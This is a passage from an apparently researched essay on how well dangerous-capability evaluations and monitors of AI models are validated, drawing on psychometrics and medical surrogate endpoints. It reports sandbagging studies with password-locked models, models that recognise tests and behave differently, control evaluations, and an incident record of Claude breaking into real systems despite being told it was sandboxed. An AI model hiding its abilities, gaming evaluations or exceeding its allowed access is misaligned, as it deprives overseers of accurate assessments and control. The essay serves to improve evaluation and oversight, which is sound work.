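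A real matrix would also be less precise than the invented one looks. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. Even that range assumes the 30 models are independent, but companies build new models on their old ones and train them on much the same data. LabBench compared five agents, which is far too few to estimate these correlations usefully.

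### Tracking general capability

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. If testers collect scores from models released over several years, even scores for unrelated skills will correlate, so a high correlation between two virology tests may only show that scores on both rise with general capability.

There is a simple way to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the virology questions and the virology tasks each have a correlation of 0.7 with a general capability score. General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them. The observed correlation was 0.55. The partial correlation, which is what remains after removing the influence of general capability, is

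(0.55 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.12

So almost all of the apparent agreement about virology would disappear.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues derived a general capability score from standard benchmarks across many language models and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability and with the amount of training computation. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

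A correlation with general capability is less damning for tests of hazardous knowledge, because a more capable model may really be more dangerous, in which case a good test should track general capability. But if the hazard test adds nothing to the general score, a developer might as well use the general score and save the expense. The hazard test is most useful where the two scores could diverge, as with a model specialised in biology or one whose developers removed virology papers from its training data.

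SecureBio's results suggest that its tests do not all measure the same thing. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and modestly higher on questions about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology, highly specialised biological knowledge and the DNA-screening test. If every score depended only on general capability, they should all have moved in the same direction. However, the differences are small, and some could be due to chance. For example, on a test of 300 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the virology gain. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how often they get the same ones right.

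### How well AI tests meet these standards

Few developers of AI benchmarks do even this last calculation. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks to assess the benchmarks' construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the articles, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This is a minimal requirement, since a test can have a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. LabBench meets it by reporting an interval of 34% to 48% around GPT-6 Astra's score.

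In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban also describe a separate analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. Saturation makes models harder to compare and tests harder to validate. Correlations depend on differences between scores, so if every recent model scores between 95% and 97%, there is very little variation left to correlate with other measures. Researchers therefore have to gather convergent and discriminant evidence while a test is still difficult. At the pace models have improved in 2026, they may have only a few months to do so.

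*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews work on biosecurity benchmarks, trials with human participants, DNA screening and company safety policies. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses on what the evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Batalis says this distance doesn't make the evaluations bad. A well-designed experiment can answer its own question without answering a larger one.

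AI developers borrowed the standard of construct validity from psychologists, who often don't meet it either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their constructs with nomological networks, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown. AI developers do have one advantage over psychologists, because they can copy a model, change its training and test it thousands of times.

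### What validity is a property of

Psychologists have also disagreed about what it means to call a test valid, and the answer affects what a developer would have to prove.

Samuel Messick argued, most fully in 1989, that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score. Content, convergent and discriminant evidence all contribute to a single judgement about whether the evidence justifies the conclusions and actions based on the score. A virology score might justify saying that a new model knows more than the last one, but not that beginners could use the model to grow a virus. Messick names two general threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as written tests leave out hands-on work, or it can measure something irrelevant, such as a model's tendency to refuse.

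Messick also includes the consequences of using a test in judging its validity. For a dangerous capability evaluation, these would include the effects of safeguards that a high score triggers. Turner encountered such safeguards when trying to use AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner ended up proofreading by hand. Delayed proofreading is a minor harm if the safeguards stop an attack, but on Messick's view a developer should track such effects.

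Michael Kane gave this view a more practical form from 1992 onwards. Kane asks the tester to write out the argument from the score to the decision, and then to look for evidence for each step. For a virology score of 61%, the steps might be:

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 61% reflects correct answers, with refusals handled sensibly | SecureBio leaves out refused questions |
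| Generalisation | The model would do as well on similar questions | It scores about the same on the shortcut-resistant version |
| Extrapolation | The model could help someone with a real failed experiment | Weak, given the LabBench results |
| Decision | That help is enough to require stronger safeguards | Mostly expert judgement |

Kane advises spending the most effort on the most doubtful step. Developers of AI tests are strongly tempted to do the opposite, because writing another 300 questions is much cheaper than watching beginners in a laboratory. Kane's approach resembles Barnett and Thiergart's demand that developers declare and justify their assumptions, although Kane was writing about exams for people.

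Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this makes validity too complicated. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. In their view, its validity doesn't depend on whether people use the readings wisely or whether the readings correlate with other variables.

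This standard is hard to meet for AI because it is not obvious that a language model has a single attribute called "virology troubleshooting". A model might answer one question from a remembered paper, the next by reading an image well, and a third by ruling out implausible options. The total score would then summarize several abilities and have no single cause. Correlations can't settle whether the attribute exists, since general capability could produce most of the same correlations.

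To check what a virology test measures, developers could train two copies of a model and leave the virology literature out of one, which psychologists can't do with people. If the virology score drops and the cyber score stays the same, virology knowledge must be among the causes of the virology score. If neither drops, the test probably measures something more general. Turner mentions existing experiments that filter training data or make a model unlearn part of what it knows, so the idea is plausible.

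Kane's approach is the most useful for a release decision, because the decision depends on several claims and a developer needs to know which is weakest. But Borsboom and colleagues are right that a well-organised argument can't make a test valid if its scores have the wrong cause. Their narrow definition also usefully separates what a test measures from what it predicts, since a test could measure virology knowledge perfectly and still be no use for predicting epidemics.

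### Predicting results that nobody has published

Some tests have outcomes to compare with, even if the outcomes are harmless. One is Bio-Probe, an exploratory evaluation that OpenAI describes in the GPT-6.2 system card (quoted by Turner). OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics, who had produced them in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared them publicly. The model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

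This design avoids several of the problems above. The model can't have read the answer in a paper, and no test writer has planted an error for it to find. The correct answers come from the academics' experiments. Since the model gives probabilities, OpenAI can check its calibration as one checks a weather forecaster's.

But 21 results is a very small sample. If a model leaned toward the correct outcome on 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 48% to 89%, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Several results from the same academic may also resemble each other, which would make the test even less precise. Coin tossing may also be too easy a comparison. Scientists tend to test hypotheses they expect to be true, and if 15 of the 21 experiments had supported theirs, a model that always answered "probably" would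 have done equally well. OpenAI would need to show that the model beats this base rate, and preferably that it beats other scientists in the same field.

A larger Bio-Probe would be well worth having. With 200 results, a success rate of 71% would have an interval of roughly 65% to 77%, and evaluators could check the written tests by seeing whether models that score higher on them also make better predictions. A larger Bio-Probe would also support the claim that a model can help researchers choose which hypotheses to test, which is the purpose OpenAI gives for Bio-Probe. An expert trying to develop something new needs that kind of help more than someone following a known recipe for a known virus, so the result would be more relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to its High one.

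### From capability to the probability of harm

A developer could gather evidence from tests with different formats, models with altered training and unpublished experiments, without anyone being harmed. Enough of this evidence could justify the claim that a score reflects a capability. It could also show that a test is bad. If a virology score predicted success in accounting as well as it predicted success in virology, the developer should stop using it to make decisions about viruses.

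Construct evidence cannot establish the probability of harm, which also depends on the defences and on how many people attack. It cannot show how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success either, because that depends on what people manage to do with the model's help, and a developer can learn this only by studying people.

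## Checking that an evaluation finds capabilities known to be present

Without studying people or waiting for an incident, a developer can measure how often its evaluation misses a capability that a model has. In the invented example of a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, this rate affected how reassuring it was when the model failed the test. Measuring it requires testing the evaluators on models known to have the capability.

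Before relying on an assay, such as a chemical test for a virus in wastewater, laboratories routinely check that it detects virus they know is present. They add the virus to clean samples, called positive controls, and run the assay on them. If the assay detects the virus in 90 out of 100, its sensitivity is 90%, and the ten misses are false negatives. They also run samples without the virus and count the false alarms, since an assay that always came out positive would have perfect sensitivity. Then they dilute the virus until the assay starts to miss it. The smallest amount it still detects reliably, usually 95% of the time, is its limit of detection.

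AI evaluations have a limit of detection too. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of its attempts, testers who allow ten attempts have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance. A 2% success rate may not matter much if each attempt takes an attacker months of laboratory work, but it matters a great deal for a cyberattack that a program can keep retrying.

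### Planting a capability

For an AI evaluation, the equivalent of adding virus to a sample is to build a model with a capability that its builders know about because they put it there. The check could run as follows:

1. The builders choose a harmless skill with clear right answers, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle, and make sure that a model has it.
2. They train the model to do badly at the puzzles unless the prompt contains a password, then use the password to confirm that the skill is still there.
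3. They mix in other models that have no hidden skill.
4. A separate team, which doesn't know how many models are hiding something, runs its usual evaluation and records a verdict on each one.
5. A referee compares the verdicts with the builders' list and counts the detections, misses and false alarms.

A model that hides a skill looks the same from outside as one that has lost it. The password lets testers confirm that the skill is still there, so they can tell whether an evaluation that found nothing was wrong. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) is an early study of such models. Early work of this kind mostly concerned whether testers could recover a locked ability, which is easier than finding out which models have one.

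Suppose the team finds 18 of 20 planted skills. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. If the sensitivity is 90%, a model's failure on the test would lower the 20% chance of danger to about 2%. That figure would be about 7% at the lower end of the interval and 0.3% at the upper end. Even if the team found all 20 skills, the lower limit would be only 83%. By the rule of three, the team would need to find about 60 planted skills without a miss to claim a sensitivity above 95%.

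This interval allows only for chance, as if the 20 skills were a random sample of the capabilities that matter. But the builders planted only skills they could think of and safely handle. An assay that detects one strain of a virus every time may miss another strain with a mutation where the assay binds, and testing ten thousand more samples of the first strain would narrow the interval without revealing the problem. Similarly, a team could become very sure that it can find hidden puzzle skills without learning whether it can find hidden virology skills. Planting skills closer to the real concern, such as troubleshooting harmless cell cultures, would help. Using different base models would also help, because 20 copies of one model, all locked in the same way, may be closer to one trial than to 20.

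### A blind exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise run by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two hid an ability that would have raised their score on some test by at least ten percentage points. The other three hid nothing, though some had odd but harmless habits. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming, and could question the models, read transcripts and inspect internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models.

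| | Underperforming models caught | Ordinary models cleared | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin would give 2.5 correct verdicts on average. In the first round, the testers judged only one of the five models fit to deploy, and it was one of the two underperformers. They caught that model in the second round but missed the other underperformer, because their confidence that it was underperforming fell from 93% to 49%.

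One detection out of two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for sensitivity. In an easier practice round with five other models, the testers had also missed one of the two underperformers. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and a single team of testers can't establish a detection rate. The exercise does show that skilled testers can miss an underperforming model even when they know that some may be present.

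The second team's task may also have been harder than ordinary testing, since the first team was trying to fool it. A model that underperforms by accident might be easier to detect. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked ability may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds because of goals it acquired in training.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a light test and what it can do after a thorough attempt to draw out its abilities. The gap can be very large, as it was for one model that usually succeeded at a software exploit once it had better tools.

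In the blind exercise, better prompts raised one underperforming model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by eight percentage points, but prompting was unreliable overall. Training worked much better. After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. One answer is far too little to teach a model a subject, so a large jump in score after such training suggests the model already had the ability.

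The worked answer had to come from the same test. Training the models on other tasks didn't help, nor did training them not to refuse. In the exercise, a stronger model wrote the worked answers, as a substitute for the few that human experts might write. A developer testing the world's strongest model has no stronger one to use, so for a dangerous task it would need an expert who is able and willing to write a correct answer.

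Training also raised the scores of some ordinary models, so it is a poor way to prove that a model was hiding capabilities. This is less of a problem for a release decision. If training on one example raises a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities from 40% to 70%, an attacker who can train the model may also reach 70%, and it hardly matters why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to developers as a short-term measure. I think developers should publish both scores, because a large gap would show outsiders that the first score depended heavily on how hard the testers had tried.

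### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a password-locked model, which responds to a password, a model in ordinary use may respond to signs that someone is testing it. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of tests than its predecessor, which is one reason to worry about this. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanov quotes experimental evidence from testers who planted false labels in some of their tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model was more likely to refuse when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, but it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final output. The testers considered the labels somewhat unconvincing.

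If testers count refusals as failures, an effect like this makes a model look less capable than it is. They can measure the effect by running identical tasks with and without the label, but this only works for cues they know about. A question about growing a dangerous virus may look like a test however it is labelled. Reading the model's reasoning helps, because GPT-5's reasoning seemed to show when it had noticed it was being tested, though that may not be true of later models.

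A model that recognizes it is being tested is a bigger problem for evaluators who want to know how it will behave than for those who want to know what it can do. To check for a capability, evaluators can train the model on a correct answer and see whether its score jumps, but they have no correct answer to train on when they want to know what the model would do if it believed nobody was watching.

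### How late a warning might come

Models keep improving, so low sensitivity can also mean that a warning comes late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this into a simple mathematical model. They place all dangers on one scale and assume that an AI system can do everything up to a level y_t, which rises over time. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test has detected a capability. Tests can miss a capability but never report one that isn't there. If r(u) is the sensitivity of testing at level u, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

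F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The integral adds up the testing between level y and the system's true level. More testing, or more sensitive testing, makes the evaluators less likely to miss everything in that range. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of missing a threshold that the system has passed by d units is exp(−kd), and the estimate is typically about 1/k below the true level.

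Testers could estimate k from positive controls. If they find 90% of the capabilities planted within a one-unit range, then exp(−k) = 0.1 and k is about 2.3. If they find only half, k is about 0.7.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold at 5, and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. If sensitivity is constant and the system gains one unit per time step, the average delay in detecting that it has crossed the threshold is 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 with the less sensitive ones. They then lower the sensitivity sharply above level 6, as might happen if the evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

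| Situation | Strong tests miss the crossing | Weak tests miss the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity | Almost never | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops soon after the threshold | About 10% | About 40% |
| Threshold lies beyond the drop | Over 80% | Over 80% |

In the last case, strong tests at the lower levels hardly help. The numbers are only illustrative, and real dangers don't lie on a single scale, but evaluators do run out of hard tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model succeeded at some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably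 automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on the test results, trends in earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

### Checking the monitors

Developers who can no longer argue that a model is incapable of harm have to show that they would detect its attempts to cause it. Positive controls can test this monitoring too. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes control evaluations, in which people invent ways for an AI to defeat its safety measures and testers check whether they work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops these tests, compares them to the precautions of a bank that expects some of its tellers to be dishonest.

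Evaluators can also use past incidents to check a monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The search found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The mistake was in selecting which transcripts to search, so even a perfect reviewer of the original set would have missed the incident.

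Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a useful check, but finding four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40%. The check was also not blind, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search.

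Staging incidents would be an easy improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. If staff had sent a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through every route each week, they might well have found the gap within days.

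### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low previously. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic concedes that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that models might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

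Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

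A reader can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion and doubt its methods, but the reassurance will not last if it depends on the models' limits. Those limits are also uncertain. Claude Mythos 5 is one of the two models the misalignment section mainly covers, and in June METR had been unable to find its upper limit even with METR's hardest tasks.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had less access than Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

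METR had raised similar doubts in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it thought that some misaligned reasoning could escape the evaluations. In March 2026, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model's ability to recognize tests might have made the assessment less sensitive.

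METR had much more access for a separate review in November, including extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up. Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had become saturated, according to the security blog. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months had passed by the time the review came out on November 5.

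## How medicine validates surrogate endpoints, and what that requires

Medical researchers also make decisions based on a stand-in for the outcome they care about, and they have often been able to find out later whether it misled them. They call this stand-in a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. The FDA, the US drug regulator, describes that outcome as how a patient feels, functions or survives.

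Surrogates save time and money. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, cites estimates that a trial in heart-attack patients needs about 4,000 people and five years to show an effect on deaths, but only 200 people and 90 minutes to show an effect on whether the coronary arteries are open. Showing that a treatment prevents strokes takes about 25,000 people and five years, while showing that it lowers blood pressure takes 200 people and one to two years. Surrogates are most useful when the true outcome is rare or far off. AI evaluators use proxy tasks for the same reason. But strokes do happen, so researchers can eventually check whether lowering blood pressure prevents them.

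### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats. These can disturb its pumping and sometimes turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The FDA approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, and an estimated 500,000 Americans took them each year, according to Molenberghs.

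In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats decreased entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months.

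| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| **All causes** | **63** | **26** |

The total death rates, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports, were 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% in the comparison group, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The surrogate had improved in every patient who entered the trial, so the drugs had done what the FDA approved them to do.

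The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and began recruiting patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial early too, because too many patients died in the first two weeks. In that period, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

A measure that correlates with an outcome isn't necessarily a valid surrogate for it. Extra heartbeats may well identify the patients most likely to die, but a drug that removes the beats won't necessarily keep those patients alive. Similarly, an AI model's virology score might correlate with danger across existing models without showing how much danger a new model adds.

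### Prentice's criterion

In the same year that CAST's first results appeared, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. A test of whether Z affects S should then also be a valid test of whether Z affects T. The main condition for this is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Here f is the probability distribution of the outcome. The condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, the outcome no longer depends on which treatment the patient received. In CAST, every effect of flecainide on survival would have to pass through the extra beats, so two patients with the same extra beats would have the same chance of dying whether or not they took the drug. The surrogate must also respond to the treatment and be related to the outcome.

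Few treatments work in only one way, so hardly any surrogate meets this condition exactly. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from a think tank that wants faster clinical trials, calls the criterion too rigid for this reason. It is also hard to check. Statisticians tried to relax it by estimating what proportion of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate:

(β − β_S) / β

where β is the whole effect on the outcome and β_S is the part that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. In one set of colorectal cancer data that Molenberghs analyses, this proportion is 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99. In ovarian cancer it is 1.34, which makes no sense as a proportion. The estimate becomes unstable when β is small, because β is in the denominator.

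### The surrogate paradox

If some of a drug's effects bypass the surrogate, the drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. These invented numbers show how it can happen:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, beats suppressed | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| No drug, beats not suppressed | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| **No drug, all** | **1,000** | **85** | **8.5%** |
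| Drug, beats suppressed | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Drug, beats not suppressed | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| **Drug, all** | **1,000** | **120** | **12%** |

In both groups, patients with suppressed beats are half as likely to die as the others. The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 30% to 80%. Someone who knew only the death rates without the drug would expect 800 × 5% + 200 × 10% = 60 deaths among 1,000 patients taking it, 25 fewer than without it. But the drug also has some other effect on the body that doubles the risk of death, whether or not a patient's beats are suppressed, so 120 patients die, 35 more than without it.

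Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate how likely the paradox is in a new study that measures only the surrogate. They use completed studies that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome to estimate how much the relation between the two varies from study to study. Even in a perfect randomised trial, nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment, so the data don't show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, therefore assume the least favourable pattern the analyst considers plausible. If harm remains possible under that pattern, their measure of how far to trust the surrogate shrinks towards zero. This cautious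 method still requires at least one trial that recorded the true outcome.

A surrogate can also miss a real effect. Molenberghs describes a trial of gamma interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug had no visible effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria, but serious infections recurred only a third as often. This is the more worrying error for dangerous capability evaluations, because a model that appears harmless on the proxy task may help an attacker in a way the task doesn't measure.

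### Evidence from many trials

Marc Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a more practical approach in 2000. They ask whether, across many trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true outcome. For patient j in trial i, their model is

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

The μ terms are the average results without the treatment. In trial i, the treatment's effect is α_i on the surrogate and β_i on the true outcome. The ε terms are the remaining differences between patients.

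The model separates two associations. The individual-level association is the correlation between ε_S and ε_T, which shows whether patients with better surrogate values than others in the same treatment group also tend to have better outcomes. The trial-level association is between α_i and β_i. It is usually measured by the trial-level R², the share of the variation in β_i between trials that the surrogate results can predict. A regulator deciding on a new drug needs the trial-level association, though a doctor advising a patient may care most about the individual-level one.

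Progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, is a better surrogate for overall survival in some cancers than in others. It is a good one in the ovarian cancer data that Molenberghs analyses, where the trial-level R² is 0.94, with an interval from 0.91 to 0.97. In one analysis of advanced colorectal cancer, the R² is only 0.57. Two other colorectal datasets give 0.82 and 0.85, but with wide intervals (0.40 to 0.95 for the first). The Institute for Progress considers the surrogate highly predictive in colorectal cancer but of little validity in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew the approval after further trials found no effect on overall survival.

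Even with unlimited data, predicting β_i from the surrogate would leave a fraction 1 − R² of its variance unexplained. With an R² of 0.94, the typical error is about a quarter of what it would be without the surrogate, because √0.06 ≈ 0.24. With an R² of 0.57, it is still about two thirds.

Researchers can turn this uncertainty into a decision rule by calculating the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true outcome. Suppose past cancer drugs extended life by half as long as they delayed the cancer's growth, and predictions based on this pattern are accurate to within two months. A new drug must then delay growth by more than four months before we can be confident that it extends life at all. If the predictions were accurate only to within five months, the threshold would be ten months, which perhaps no drug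 would reach.

Because α_i and β_i each have one value per trial, a trial gives only one point, however many patients it has. Researchers sometimes get more points by treating each hospital as a small trial. Molenberghs does this with 190 patients at 36 centres for macular degeneration, an eye disease, and finds an R² of 0.69 between effects on eyesight after six months and after a year.

### From "reasonably likely" to validated

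The FDA distinguishes candidate, reasonably likely and validated surrogates. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* quotes the FDA as saying that a reasonably likely surrogate has a "strong mechanistic and/or epidemiologic rationale" but too little clinical data to count as validated. A validated surrogate has both the rationale and the data. US law makes a similar distinction, under which a marker "known to predict" clinical benefit can support traditional approval, according to FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.

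A reasonably likely surrogate can support accelerated approval, which has existed since 1992. FDA and NIH's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines accelerated approval as a route for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company can sell the drug based on the surrogate, but must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the real benefit. For example, the FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib because it improved patients' blood results, and Hsiao and Parast note that later studies found longer survival.

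Other cases went worse. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, although FDA statisticians had found no association between plaque changes and patients' symptoms in the main trials. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned, and the drug, which cost $56,000 a year, later left the market. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Confirming Hope* also describes eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA approved in 2016 after a small trial showed a slight increase in a muscle protein. The FDA then approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate, and no study had confirmed a benefit for any of them when the memo appeared.

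Confirmatory evidence often arrives late or not at all. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval are overdue or behind schedule. According to the Institute for Progress, cancer drugs typically stay on the market even when such studies find no improvement in survival. Many drugs never go through accelerated approval. A study covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* found that most adult cancer drug approvals over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogates.

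Many surrogates in regular use have little evidence behind them. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis relating effects on the surrogate to effects on patients, and only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. The Federation of American Scientists reports that just one of 15 FDA validation studies in cancer found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival.

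Validating a surrogate can take a long time even when the data already exist. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013. The project needed no new trials, because researchers had measured bone density in osteoporosis trials for decades. Nobody has a comparable set of results for a dangerous capability evaluation.

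### Trial-level surrogacy for language models

Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, applies these methods to language-model products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. A company that changes a prompt or swaps a model can test whether the change helps users by running an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. An offline evaluation, which scores the system's answers without involving users, is faster. Each product change corresponds to a clinical trial, with an effect on the evaluation score and an effect on users.

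Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. For one half of the proof, suppose every change affects users only through the quality that the evaluation measures. Some changes raise quality by one point and others by two, but in both cases a coin toss decides whether the change helps or harms users, and the size of the effect is always the same. Prentice's condition holds within each A/B test because users respond only to quality. Trial-level surrogacy fails because a change that raises quality by two points is still as likely to harm users as to help them.

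Prentice's condition can fail even when the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on users. Suppose each change improves the score and the users' experience by the same amount, but unrelated random noise affects each measurement. A single noisy score doesn't fully capture what the change did, so knowing whether a user had the new version still helps to predict that user's experience.

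Noise can also hide a useful relationship. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true effects on the evaluation explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. The reliability of the measured effects is 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.5 for the A/B tests. A company that simply correlated its past results would find an R² of

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The company might then discard a good evaluation. If it knows how noisy its measurements are, it can correct for the noise and recover a figure close to 0.6.

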